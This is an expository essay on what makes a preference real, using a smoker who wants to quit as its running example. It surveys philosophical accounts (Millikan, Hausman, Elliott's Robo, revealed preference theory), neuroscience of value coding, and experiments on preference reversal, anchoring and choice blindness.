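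Millikan doesn't discuss smoking there, but her account could apply to it in at least two ways. Suppose the smoker's craving comes from a learning system whose function is to make her seek whatever has rewarded her. If nicotine counts as a reward, the system has performed its function, and she has a real desire for cigarettes. But nicotine acts on the brain directly, and few of her ancestors encountered it. If that means the system is working in conditions it was not designed for, her craving may be more like the view through a stereoscope. It would still push her towards the shop, but it might not be a desire for anything definite. The answer depends on what the system was selected to do, which is a fact about the distant past that neither she nor her friend can check. Even if they knew it, they would know only what each of her states is for, and would still need a way to rank them.

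Millikan also thinks that Dennett's method can mistake a regular effect of what people do for something they want. William insults everyone he hopes to impress, because he belittles their achievements by comparing them with his own. James sincerely adores all children and animals, and he wins people over by admiring theirs. We can predict both effects, but neither man intends his. Dennett has a fair answer to this example if he counts dispositions. James would presumably go on admiring a dog even if this annoyed its owner, so interpreting him as trying to charm people would lead to some wrong predictions about his behaviour.

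### Ranking everything at once

In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), Hausman takes a preference to be a total comparative evaluation, meaning that the person ranks one option above another in light of everything that matters to her. For the smoker, that includes her craving, her lungs, her daughter and the misery of the first week without cigarettes. Her preference is the ranking she reaches after taking all of these into account. This ranking, together with her beliefs about what she can do and what will follow, explains what she chooses.

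Hausman denies that choices alone reveal preferences, because beliefs also help explain choices. In a case like the smoker's, the evaluation she has made determines what she prefers, and her purchases, reports and regrets are all evidence of that evaluation.

This is close to what her friend wants to know, but weakness of will makes it difficult to apply. Suppose that she thinks it over, ranks quitting first, believes that she could manage it, and buys the cigarettes anyway. If a total evaluation always determines what she does, then she can't really have ranked quitting first, and her purchase shows what she preferred after all. If a craving can overpower the evaluation, then her preference doesn't fully explain her choice, and we need some other way to tell whether the evaluation or the craving was her preference. She may also never have compared the two options with all her considerations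 in mind. On Hausman's account she then has no preference, just as she might have none on Fodor's.

### The marionette from Mars

The main argument for placing preferences inside the person is that two beings could behave alike but differ in what they want. Christopher Peacocke's example, from *Sense and Content* (1983), is a body controlled from Mars. As Byrne explains, the body has no brain, and a computer selects its movements from an enormous list of conditionals that specify what a typical human being would do given a certain history and stimulus. Peacocke says it has no beliefs or desires because it is only a marionette.

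Fodor, Millikan and Hausman could all agree that the computer has no preferences, but for different reasons. Fodor could say that it looks up each movement in its list, so it doesn't need a stored sentence that plays the role of a desire. Millikan could say that its states have the function of imitating a human being rather than getting food or avoiding pain. Hausman could say that nothing in it compares two options, since the list already contains the result of every comparison that a typical human would make.

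The example gets some of its force from the Martians, because we don't credit a puppet with the wishes of the people who pull its strings. Byrne thinks the Martians are a distraction. If it mattered that thinking beings controlled the body, an interpreter would have to find out whether the Martians could think, and they might be puppets of the Venusians, who might be puppets of the Plutonians. Byrne also thinks our opinion should stay the same if we shrank the computer to the size of a brain and put it inside the skull. We would then be looking at someone who walks, talks and makes plans like anyone else, but has an unusual brain. Byrne finds Peacocke's verdict debatable, and it is certainly less obvious without the Martians.

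An interpretivist can reject the verdict, or accept it and let the interpreter know what is inside the body. Dennett is more dismissive of such cases. In a passage that Millikan quotes, he imagines asking physicists whether an object that attracts iron but lacks the inner alignment of a magnet should be called a magnet. He says they would have much more important things to worry about, because their whole picture of magnetism would have collapsed. He would feel the same about a believer with a head full of sawdust.

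The size of the list gives some support to Dennett's attitude. If the body's surroundings could change in only two ways each second, a single minute could go in 2<sup>60</sup> ways, or about a billion billion, and the list would need an entry for each. Nothing that fits inside a skull could hold such a list. A real device would have to save space by reusing inner states, and some of those states might then begin to look like beliefs and desires. But if Peacocke is right about the case as he describes it, there is more to wanting than behaviour, even if nobody could ever build the body.

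The marionette and the smoker also illustrate different claims. The marionette would show that something could behave like a person and want nothing, whereas the smoker's friend is comparing two people who behave alike and both want things, one of whom would rather quit. Byrne's walker who forgot the rabbit doesn't provide such a pair, because what he would have told a hunter distinguishes him from a walker who missed it. Lewis's injured smoker does, since her wish to quit never shows in anything she would do. Yet Lewis finds her desire by applying the best scheme of interpretation to human beings in general. An interpretivist can therefore accept that two people can behave alike and want different things, as long as the interpreter can look inside them and compare them with others.

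### The monk who wants nothing

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek described another case in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007). A Zen monk gazing across a valley believes that the mountain on the other side is Everest and not K2, but he is indifferent among all things, so asking him to bet on it would be useless. They argued that if such a monk is even conceivable, no account can tie credences to preferences by definition. Their argument is about belief, but it also matters for wanting, because Dennett, Davidson and Lewis all work out beliefs and desires together.

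Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, explains the problem with a bet that pays Sally $1 if a certain claim is true and nothing otherwise. Her credence in the claim should be

(utility of the bet − utility of nothing) / (utility of $1 − utility of nothing).

If the bet is two-thirds of the way from getting nothing to getting $1 in her ranking, her credence is 2/3. A dollar, the bet and nothing all have the same utility for the monk, so the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined.

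The obvious reply is that no such monk is possible, since even he would prefer an end to suffering over a kick in the shins. Elliott thinks this reply misses the point, because the same problem arises for people who do have preferences. A whole pattern of preferences often fits more than one set of credences. For example, the smoker's ranking fits both the mild and the severe reading.

Elliott makes the case harder by adding a second monk. Zee and Zed are both indifferent to everything, but their credences differ. Lewis would ask how their choices would change if they learned something new, but they would still be indifferent whatever they learned. Charity may not help either, since they may have had the same experiences and seen the same evidence. Patrick Maher, an interpretivist who treats credences and utilities as devices for making sense of a person's preferences, would have to either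 say that there is no fact about which credences the monks have or look for some further test.

Elliott's own solution is to ask what the monks would prefer if their desires changed and their beliefs stayed the same. Suppose Zee's credence that the mountain is Everest is 0.9 and Zed's is 0.6. Suppose they both also come to like tea and biscuits, so that a cup of tea has a utility of 1, a biscuit 0.9 and nothing 0. We offer each a choice between a biscuit and a bet that pays a cup of tea if the mountain is Everest. The bet is worth 0.9 to Zee, so he doesn't mind which he gets. It is worth only 0.6 to Zed, so he takes the biscuit. The difference in their credences would therefore show in these preferences, though it never did in their actual ones.

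To show how an interpreter could use such facts, Elliott describes a semi-transparent robot called Robo. It has one compartment for beliefs and another for desires, though at first we don't know what any of their states mean. Many combinations of states produce the same behaviour. But we can learn what Robo would prefer if we kept the first compartment in its present state and put the second into each of its possible states. Elliott argues that, on any decision theory much like the standard one, two different sets of credences will produce different preferences for at least one of those states. We can then do the same for desires. He admits that people are messier than Robo and that no human brain will fit any decision theory exactly, so we should look for the states that come closest.

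This is a good answer to Eriksson and Hájek, since it ties credences to preferences and still leaves room for the monk. But it works because we can look inside Robo and keep one part of him fixed. An interpreter outside the monastery could give Zed a taste for biscuits and watch what he does, but wouldn't know whether his opinion of the mountain had stayed the same. Elliott calls his view realist, and thinks facts about credences probably depend on something in people's heads. Interpretivists can adopt his method only if they let the interpreter use facts about inner states as well as behaviour.

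The same problem arises for desires. Two smokers might both be certain that nothing they do will free them from the habit. One would love to be free of it and the other would not, but neither sees any point in trying, or even in talking about it. Each thinks all her options lead to the same future, so the difference in their desires gives neither a reason to act differently. If we convinced them both that a new pill works, the first would take it and the second would refuse. A realist will say that the news revealed a difference that was already there. We could be sure of that only if we knew that the news changed nothing but their beliefs. This is hard to assume, because in some experiments people seem to form their preferences while they are choosing.

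### Mindless economics

Economists have had their own version of this argument since 1938, when Paul Samuelson published his work on what became known as revealed preference. On the strictest form of the theory, saying that someone prefers coffee to tea just summarises what she chooses, or would choose. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a strict form in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), arguing that economists should test their theories only against choices, and that two theories which predict the same choices are the same theory. By that standard, saying that one of the two hopeless smokers would love to be free means something only if it implies a difference in what she would choose.

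In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) argue against both claims. They hold that preferences are real mental states, with the same standing as electrons in a physical theory. If Franz leaves his office and walks to Starbucks, we explain this by saying that he wanted coffee and believed Starbucks had some and his office didn't. They see no reason to treat this desire and belief as mere shorthand for his walking there.

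Against the first claim, Dietrich and List point out that the evidence available to a science grows. Microscopes revealed what earlier generations could only guess at, and economists could likewise learn to use verbal reports or brain measurements. Against the second, they argue that a theory can be about more than the evidence for it. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. We can't see an electron, only the trail of droplets it leaves in a cloud chamber, but hardly anyone concludes that electrons don't exist. Dietrich and List recommend accepting whatever our best theories need to be true, so if the best explanation of behaviour involves preferences, we should believe that preferences exist.

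According to Dietrich and List, Hausman shares their conclusion but rejects the comparison with electrons. He thinks beliefs and desires are part of ordinary reality, like tables and chairs, and that economists borrow them. Dietrich and List answer that a sceptic who doubts desires are real will doubt the everyday ones too, so the realist still needs an argument.

The comparison with electrons also raises a difficulty, which they discuss. Economists usually represent preferences under risk with a utility function, but its scale is as arbitrary as the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius, so many functions fit the same choices equally well. Most economists would say there is no fact about which of these functions is correct. Realists about preferences therefore need not believe that every feature of the theory is real, but they do have to say which features are. For the smoker, one disputed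 feature is how much she dreads illness.

In *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* (2020), Christopher Clarke questions what Dietrich and List mean by a mental state. If a preference is whatever plays a certain role between what happens to a person and what she does, he argues, then claims about it amount to claims about how she is disposed to respond, and the sharp contrast between mental states and behaviour disappears. The Robo example suggests one way to resist this. We can describe how each of Robo's compartments would work if we reset the other by hand, even if nothing he senses would ever reset it. But someone who defines preferences by their role has to count such interventions as part of the role, or Clarke's objection succeeds.

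The strict theory has an older problem with belief. Suppose the smoker takes a packet of tobacco, thinking it is herbal. We can't say that she prefers tobacco to going without, because she didn't know she was choosing tobacco. Critics have concluded that revealed preference theorists can't avoid mental states, and so may as well accept them all. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) argues that this concedes too much. The theorist needs some facts about the person's mind to describe the options as she sees them, but can still hold that her preference among those options is a matter of what she chooses.

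Thoma's version handles the smoker's case better than the strict one. If she is convinced that she would relapse by evening, her options at the counter are to smoke now or to have a miserable afternoon and smoke later. She chooses to smoke now, but we can't infer from this how she ranks smoking against quitting for good. We would need to know what she would choose if she thought she could succeed. Thoma's version lets us use that hypothetical choice even if she never gets the option, though we can't appeal to anything behind the choice if she would choose differently on different days.

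Another common complaint is that a summary of choices can't explain them, since it only repeats what happened. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that an explanation need not cite a cause, and that a single ranking explains many choices by unifying them. Dennett could say much the same of his patterns. Millikan would not be satisfied, because on her view we need to know what produced a pattern before we are justified in expecting it to continue.

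Francesco Guala takes a middle position in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental* (2019). He thinks a preference is a disposition to choose that depends on the person's beliefs, and that many different inner mechanisms could produce it. Glass and porcelain are both fragile, though they have different structures, and we can call them fragile without knowing what those structures are. Similarly, an economist can say that a shopper, a firm and a pigeon all prefer one thing to another without claiming that they have the same thing inside them. On this view, the smoker prefers to quit if she is disposed to choose quitting when she believes she can, whatever in her brain produces that disposition. Guala can therefore accept that something inside her explains the disposition without saying that it is her preference.

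Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, remarks on how long the theory has lasted despite so much criticism, and it still has considerable influence among economists. Part of the reason may be that its defenders and critics use the concept of preference for different purposes. To predict how many packets of cigarettes a tobacconist will sell after a tax rise, we may need only a good summary of past purchases. But if a true preference can differ from what someone chooses, a theory that identifies preferences with actual choices can't be a theory of true preferences.

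### Neurons that track value

Neither Dietrich and List nor Hausman bases the argument for realism on brain scans. Dietrich and List reject the idea that economists should explain choices by brain processes instead of mental states, because they think the mind belongs to a higher level of description. But they allow neuroscience as evidence, and a realist would naturally hope to find something in the brain that ranks options.

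Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported a promising candidate in *Neurons in the Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value* (2006). They offered two monkeys repeated choices between different amounts of two juices, and recorded 931 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. They worked out the relative value of the juices to each monkey from the amounts at which it chose them equally often. For example, if a monkey is indifferent between one drop of grape juice and three drops of water, and we count a drop of water as one unit of value, then a drop of grape juice is worth three. The monkey will usually choose one drop of grape juice over two drops of water, which are worth two units, but will usually choose six drops of water, worth six units, over one drop of grape juice.

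Some neurons tracked the value of one of the juices on offer, so they would respond differently to two drops of water and six, whichever juice the monkey chose. Others tracked the value of the chosen juice. They would respond more to six drops of water than to one of grape juice, but about equally to three drops of water and one of grape juice. A third group indicated which juice the monkey had chosen. The responses did not depend on which side each juice was on or which way the monkey moved its eyes to choose. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad concluded that the monkeys were comparing goods rather than movements.

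For a realist, this looks very much like a ranking inside the head. The signals put different goods on a single scale, as Hausman's comparisons seem to require, and they occur in an animal that can't talk. But they could still be a by-product of choosing. To address this, Sébastien Ballesta, Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues passed electric currents through the same region in monkeys (*Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causally Related to Economic Choices*, 2020). A weak current raised the value of particular offers and so biased the choices in a predictable direction, while a strong current made the choices more erratic. This is better evidence than the recordings alone for a state with a causal role, although a monkey choosing between two juices faces a much simpler problem than the smoker.

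In *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences without Choices* (2014), Alec Smith, Douglas Bernheim, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel recorded the brain activity of people who were looking at pictures of foods and had nothing to decide. The people later made real choices, and the researchers built statistical models that related these choices to the earlier activity. The models could then predict choices involving foods and groups of people that the researchers hadn't used to build them. Smith and colleagues claimed only that the predictions were accurate enough to show that the method is feasible. Still, their result suggests that some of what determines a choice is already present when a person isn't being asked to choose. It doesn't show that the person has already ranked the options, since she may only have reacted to each food on its own.

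### Choosing without values

Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv doubt that the brain needs to compute economic value. In *The Case against Economic Values in the Orbitofrontal Cortex (or Anywhere Else in the Brain)* (2021), they question whether the brain by default gives each option a number on a common scale and compares the numbers. They agree that the activity of many neurons rises and falls with researchers' estimates of value. But value is closely related to other things, such as how much attention an option attracts or how likely the animal is to choose it, so a neuron that tracks one of these will also seem to track value.

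They also describe ways to choose that don't involve such a number. A person can follow a simple rule, such as always buying the brand she recognises. She can also learn directly what to do in a given situation. Suppose each time the smoker lights a cigarette after coffee and enjoys it, she becomes a little more likely to do so next time. Eventually she will smoke almost every time she has coffee, and an observer could calculate how much she values the cigarette. But she has learned only a tendency to light up after coffee, which doesn't require anything inside her to represent that value.

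If Hayden and Niv are right, their argument threatens some realist views more than others. Fodor's sentences and Hausman's evaluations don't have to be numbers on a scale, and a person can rank quitting above smoking without having a quantity of value for each. Dietrich and List deny that a good theory of choice must describe people as maximising anything, and they mention theories on which people settle for the first option that is good enough. Guala's view requires only dispositions, which include learned habits.

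The difficulty is greater if people have only habits. The smoker may have learned to buy a packet when she passes the shop, and to tell her doctor that she wants to quit, without any state that connects the two. A realist who looks in her head for a comparison between smoking and quitting would find none, and would have to conclude that she has no true preference. Nobody has shown that people are like this in general, and someone who lies awake weighing her health against her habit seems to be doing more than repeating what she has learned. But she may make the comparison only on such nights, and store no result that her friend could discover in the morning.

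Another problem is that researchers label a brain signal "value" because it matches a measure of valuing that they chose before looking at the brain. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad worked out the value of each juice from the monkeys' choices and then looked for neurons that matched. Smith and colleagues fitted their models to choices, and other researchers use ratings. The choice of measure hardly matters for a monkey that likes grape juice. But suppose we use the same data on the smoker's brain activity to build two models, one matched to her purchases and the other to how she rates her options on a calm Sunday. The first may well indicate that she values smoking more, and the second that she values quitting more, because we matched the data to different measures.

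Realists can answer that all measurement starts this way. The first people to make thermometers could check them only against their own sense of hot and cold. Later, they trusted the thermometer more than their hands. Water from a deep well feels warm in winter and cool in summer, but a thermometer shows that its temperature hardly changes. Similarly, a measure of value that was first based on choices could eventually show that somebody who keeps choosing one thing really prefers another.

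That is a fair account of how measurement can improve on its initial evidence, but people came to trust thermometers partly because different kinds, filled with different substances, gave readings that largely agreed and fitted simple laws. The equivalent for the smoker would be for two models, one built from her purchases and the other from her ratings, to converge as they improved, perhaps on a single state that explained both why she buys cigarettes and why she regrets it. If the models kept disagreeing, we would have two reliable measurements and still need a reason to call one of them her preference.

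## Experiments on preferences formed at the moment of choice

Two measures of what someone wants can disagree even if nobody looks inside her head. Since about 1970, psychologists have devised experiments in which people rank the same two options in opposite orders, depending on how the experimenter asks. Many concluded that people often form a preference while answering the question, instead of retrieving a ranking they already had. They call the result a constructed preference. If they are right, the smoker's friend may be looking for a ranking that doesn't exist until somebody asks.

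### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had noticed that people pay most attention to the probabilities when they choose between bets, and to the prize when they put a price on a bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, built pairs of bets that would turn this difference into an inconsistency. One pair consisted of:

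- a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a risky bet, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The safe bet has an expected value of 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = $3.95, and the risky bet has an expected value of 0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2 = $3.94.

In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates said which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. A student with a single ranking of the bets should ask more for the one he chose. Lichtenstein and Slovic reported how often each combination of answers occurred across six pairs:

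| | Higher price for the safe bet | Higher price for the risky bet |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the risky bet | 3.1% | 45.9% |

When students chose the safe bet, they later asked more for the risky one 83% of the time, but when they chose the risky bet, they asked more for the safe one only 6% of the time. Of the 173 students, 127 reversed every time they chose a safe bet. Students rated their preferences just as strong when they reversed as when they were consistent, so they weren't indifferent between the bets.

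Random slips around a single ranking can't explain these results, though a systematic bias in one of the two tasks still could. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested the idea of random slips by supposing that a student truly prefers the safe bet with the same probability p in both tasks, and that he misreports his preference at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. On these assumptions, the proportions in the table determine p × (1 − p). That product can't be more than 0.25, its value when p is a half, but it came out at 0.27 or more in all three of their experiments.

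Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people pricing a bet, unlike people choosing between bets, start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for everything else, but not by enough. This bias hardly matters for a bet that almost always pays $4, but it matters a great deal for one that pays $16 a third of the time. On average, the students asked $3.56 more than the expected value of the risky bets and 7 cents less than that of the safe ones. In a second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, changing how much larger the risky bet's prize was affected the prices but not the choices, while changing the possible losses did the reverse.

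In the third experiment, 14 students played for real money on a roulette wheel. They made every choice and named every price three times, and before the final round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and urged them to reconsider. Six still priced the other bet higher whenever they chose the safe one, and five did so some of the time.

The experimenter then tried to talk 11 of them out of it. If gentle persuasion failed, he described a game called a money pump. Suppose a student prices the bets above at the averages, $7.50 for the risky bet and $3.88 for the safe one. The student buys the risky bet from the experimenter for $7.50, swaps it for the safe bet, which he would rather play, and sells that back for $3.88. He has lost $3.62, owns neither bet, and can be led through the same trades again. Six students changed their answers after a little persuasion, and three changed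 only after hearing about the money pump. The other two refused and insisted that both of their answers reflected how they felt.

### Economists try to remove the effect

A ranking that depends on the form of the question is a problem for economics, which usually assumes that one set of preferences determines both choices and prices. David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show that careless experiments had produced the effect. *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) lists more than a dozen possible explanations. Students might have been confused, might not have cared about imaginary money, or might have named high prices out of a habit of bargaining. The effect might also have arisen because the experimenters were psychologists, who have a reputation for deceiving their subjects.

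In Grether and Plott's first experiment, 44 people received a flat fee and 46 played for real money, with six pairs of bets each. People who chose the safe bet priced the risky one higher 56% of the time for a flat fee and 70% of the time for real money, even though the real-money group could lose by answering carelessly and so should have reversed less often. Grether and Plott also let people say they were indifferent, and in a second experiment they removed the language of buying and selling from some of the instructions. The reversals persisted, and they admitted they had failed to explain them away.

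The effect has held up well since. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found it among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, even with bets that lose money on average. It weakened, however, when Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, had people bid for bets in repeated auctions, with real money and feedback after each round. By the fifth round, the lopsided pattern of reversals had largely gone. Collins and James (2015) attribute reversals to both the way the experimenter asks and an element of chance in each answer. So the original finding is secure, but it describes people's answers to unfamiliar questions more accurately than their answers to practised ones.

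### Prices from social security numbers

People might have firmer preferences about ordinary goods than about bets, which are odd things to price. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), showed 55 MIT business students some wine, chocolates, books and computer accessories. The students first wrote down whether they would buy each item at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, an effectively random number. They then stated the most they would pay. They knew that either answer might lead to a real purchase.

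Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. The gaps for the other items were similar. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a trackball. The digits seemed to affect how much students would pay for either item, but hardly ever which one they valued more.

The digits changed people's preferences as well as the prices they offered, because a price summarises many preferences. Someone who would pay at most $30 for a keyboard prefers it to any smaller sum but would rather have any larger sum. If other digits would have led her to offer $50, then whether she preferred the keyboard to $40 depended on her social security number.

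Ariely and his colleagues suggest that people have a range of acceptable prices rather than a definite one. In their example, a woman whose number ends in 25 might have been willing to pay anywhere between $5 and $30 for an average bottle of wine. When asked whether she would pay $25, she could answer either way, because that price falls within her range. If she says yes, she treats the matter as settled and will also pay at least $25 for a better bottle. Her answers are consistent from then on, and an economist who saw only those answers might conclude that they came from fixed preferences.

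To rule out ignorance about the goods as an explanation, Ariely and colleagues had 132 people listen to an unpleasant noise before saying how much they would have to be paid to hear it again. Those first asked whether they would repeat it for 50 cents demanded an average of 60 cents, while those first asked about 10 cents demanded 40. Both groups wanted more for longer noises, and the gap between them did not close over nine trials. In another experiment, 90 people ranked the noise against annoyances such as just missing a bus. Their social security numbers affected the price they demanded but not the ranking.

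The effect doesn't require money. At Berkeley, 59 people tasted a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade and then considered whether to drink more of it or listen to the noise. When the experimenters first mentioned one minute of noise, people would put up with an average of 82 seconds of it to avoid the drink, compared with 162 seconds when the experimenters first mentioned three minutes. So the average person would have chosen the drink over two minutes of noise in the first group, but not in the second.

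These results have replicated less well than preference reversal. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the procedure with ordinary goods and found very weak effects, and none for lotteries, according to the abstract that the economist Jason Collins quotes in *Replicating anchoring effects*. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List (2014) repeated the noise experiment and found a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. When 316 students in Amsterdam rolled a ten-sided die to set an opening price for a bottle of wine, the fifth with the highest rolls asked only about 7% more than the fifth with the lowest, a difference that chance could easily produce.

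*The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) describes the evidence that random numbers affect people's estimates of facts as solid, but the findings on preferences as inconsistent. One possible reason is that people adjust their valuations towards a number only if they suspect that it is related to the item's worth. *Anchoring on valuations and perceived informativeness* (Ioannidis, 2023) tests this hypothesis. A student in Amsterdam who had just rolled the die could hardly suspect such a relation. The threefold gap in the price of a keyboard is therefore a poor guide to how much an arbitrary number usually changes people's valuations, though the idea of a range of acceptable prices doesn't depend on that gap.

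### Defending a choice one didn't make

In the experiments described so far, people knew what they had chosen. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports an experiment at Lund University in Sweden in which 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the one they found more attractive. Each person saw 15 pairs. On three of them, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

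People noticed 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. Including people who claimed afterwards to have noticed something raises the figure to at most 26%. People given unlimited time did somewhat better than those given two or five seconds, but it made no difference whether the two faces looked alike. Johansson and Hall named the effect choice blindness.

People explained the choices they hadn't made as confidently and in as much detail as the ones they had. Some mentioned features that only the swapped face had, which can't have been the reason for the original choice. Others gave a reason that fitted only the face they had picked, such as a smile, while holding a photograph of a woman who looked solemn. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's BPS Digest that interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that some had noticed the swap and were too polite to say so.

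The experiment shows that people can be wrong about why they chose something, and even about what they chose, but not that they had no preference when they pointed. Somebody may slightly prefer one stranger's face for two seconds and keep no memory of it. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013), in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?*, repeated the experiment but had an interviewer help people recall in detail how they had made their choice. About 80% then detected the swap, far more than without such help, so at least some of what went into the choice could still be recalled.

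A later experiment gives stronger evidence for construction. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2014), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people the same pairs of faces again after the swaps. People who had unknowingly accepted a face they had rejected became much more likely to choose it the second time. In ordinary experiments on this question, people who pick one of two items often like it more afterwards, but they may have liked it more all along. The card trick avoids that problem because the face people became more likely to choose was the one they had liked less.

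The same group and others have found choice blindness for the taste of jam, the smell of tea, and moral and political opinions. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) produced the reverse effect: people confidently rejected the face they wanted when they reached it through a seemingly wrong movement, and this too changed their later preferences. The basic effect therefore seems robust, although much of the evidence comes from Lund and concerns choices people had little reason to care about.

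In their *Choice Blindness summary* (2011), the Lund researchers still call reports about choice an indispensable foundation for the humanities and social sciences.

### Three readings of the experiments

Suppose a doctor asks the smoker to choose between a course that would help her quit and a year's supply of cigarettes, and she chooses the course. An hour later he asks her to put a price on each, and she names a higher price for the cigarettes. We can understand her in three ways.

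One view is that she has had a stable preference between the two options all along, and one of her answers is a mistaken measure of it. Plott came to defend a version of this view, the discovered preference hypothesis (1996). He held that people facing a new problem act on impulse and make mistakes. As they gain experience, get feedback and have a reason to care, they discover the preferences they had from the start, and their choices come to reflect them. On this view, the Lund faces and the MIT noise are evidence about how beginners choose.

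The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson defends something similar in *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?* (2008). He thinks people have inherent preferences, which are dispositions to like or dislike things, including things they have never encountered. Such a disposition may have no effect until someone tries the product, but a shop assistant's description of the product doesn't create the disposition. He allows that the wording of a question can affect an answer, especially at first, but thinks researchers have focused so much on such effects that they neglect the preferences people already have.

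On one reading, she has a different preference in each context. She really ranks the course higher when she compares the two directly, and really ranks the cigarettes higher when she thinks about money, so neither answer is a mistake. Simonson's earlier work with Amos Tversky fits this reading. In *Choice in Context* (1992), they offered people two cameras, priced at $170 and $240, and about half chose each. When they added a third at $470, 57% chose the $240 camera and only 22% chose the cheapest. The $240 camera was now a compromise between the other two. In *Context-Dependent Preferences* (1993), Tversky and Simonson built a model in which an option's value depends on the other options available.

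Some of the students who reversed their bets also saw themselves this way. One told Lichtenstein and Slovic that he used one model for choosing and another for pricing. He admitted that neither was quite accurate, but said they were good enough for betting and that he wouldn't change them.

**No preference until someone asks.** On this view, she had cravings, fears and memories before the doctor's questions, but no ranking of the course against the cigarettes. Slovic defends the view in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). Tversky and Richard Thaler (1990) compared it to that of a baseball umpire who says pitches are neither balls nor strikes until he calls them. In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* (2006), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec argued that people may not even know whether a familiar experience is pleasant. They asked some students whether they would pay to hear Ariely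 read poetry, and others whether they would attend if he paid them. When both groups learned the reading would be free, far more of those who had first considered paying wanted to go.

The psychologist Nick Chater, who worked with the Lund group on the 2014 experiment, takes the view furthest. In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), he argues that there are no hidden beliefs or motives to discover. We seem to see a whole scene in sharp detail, but we take in a little at a time, and the brain supplies the next part as we look for it. Chater thinks we are under a similar illusion about what we want. In his view, we invent an answer when a question comes up, and we seem consistent because we model each new answer on earlier ones.

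Chater claims much more than these experiments show. Nearly every student valued the keyboard above the trackball, though few are likely to have had an earlier answer to copy. He could say that they all improvised in the same way because keyboards are more useful, but their shared sense of what is useful then looks rather like a standing preference. Slovic's more modest position is that people construct preferences when a choice is unfamiliar or complicated, or when their values conflict. This covers the smoker's choice well enough and still allows her to have a settled preference against being poisoned.

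### Evidence that could separate them

If people have stable preferences that they gradually discover, practice should bring each person's choices and prices together, at a level that depends on the person and not on how the experiment began. The auction results seem to support this, since the reversals became less lopsided with repetition. But Ariely and colleagues point out that those bidders had adjusted their bids towards the market price. In their own auctions, which used the unpleasant noise, bids converged within each group of six to eight people, but groups that had started from a high number stayed far above those that had started from a low one. With practice, people came to agree with the others in their group, which we would not expect if each person were discovering how much she minded the noise.

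A better test would therefore let people practise alone, start them from different numbers, and see whether their prices converged. The nine trials with the noise were roughly such a test, and the prices didn't converge. Plott could answer that nine trials in 25 minutes are too few.

Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman (1990), in *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, also tested whether people's choices were consistent with one another by having them choose between each bet and a fixed sum that lay between the two prices. The student who chose the safe bet but priced it at $3.88 and the risky one at $7.50 could be offered $5 instead of each bet. If he prefers $5 to either bet, his choices are consistent and he priced the risky bet too high. If he prefers the risky bet to $5 and $5 to the safe bet, his choices are circular, because he also chose the safe bet over the risky one. About two-thirds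 of the reversals came from overpricing the risky bet, and only about a tenth involved circular choices.

This result fits the view that people have stable preferences, because it suggests that choices reveal those preferences and that the errors lie in the prices. It fits the context reading equally well if people have one consistent ranking for choosing and another for pricing. It is also compatible with the view that preferences are constructed, because someone who follows the same procedure every time will give consistent answers without having stored those answers.

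Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) suggest what such recipes might be. Under certain conditions, people who rated how attractive a bet was seemed to add its probability to its value, while people who priced it seemed to multiply them, and both groups drew on the same underlying scales. Suppose one bet offers a 90% chance of $10 and another a 30% chance of $40. If we score each 10% of probability as one point and each $10 of prize as one point, adding gives 9 + 1 = 10 for the first bet and 3 + 4 = 7 for the second. Multiplying gives 9 × 1 = 9 and 3 × 4 = 12. The same attitudes to chance and money produce opposite rankings. If people work like this, they can discover their stable attitudes to chance and money, but not a stable ranking of bets.

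If the context reading is right, people should stand by both answers when someone points out the conflict. Two of the 11 students did, and the other nine changed their minds. That suggests most of the students thought at least one answer was a mistake, though an experimenter who argues with a student until he changes his mind may be helping to construct the new answer.

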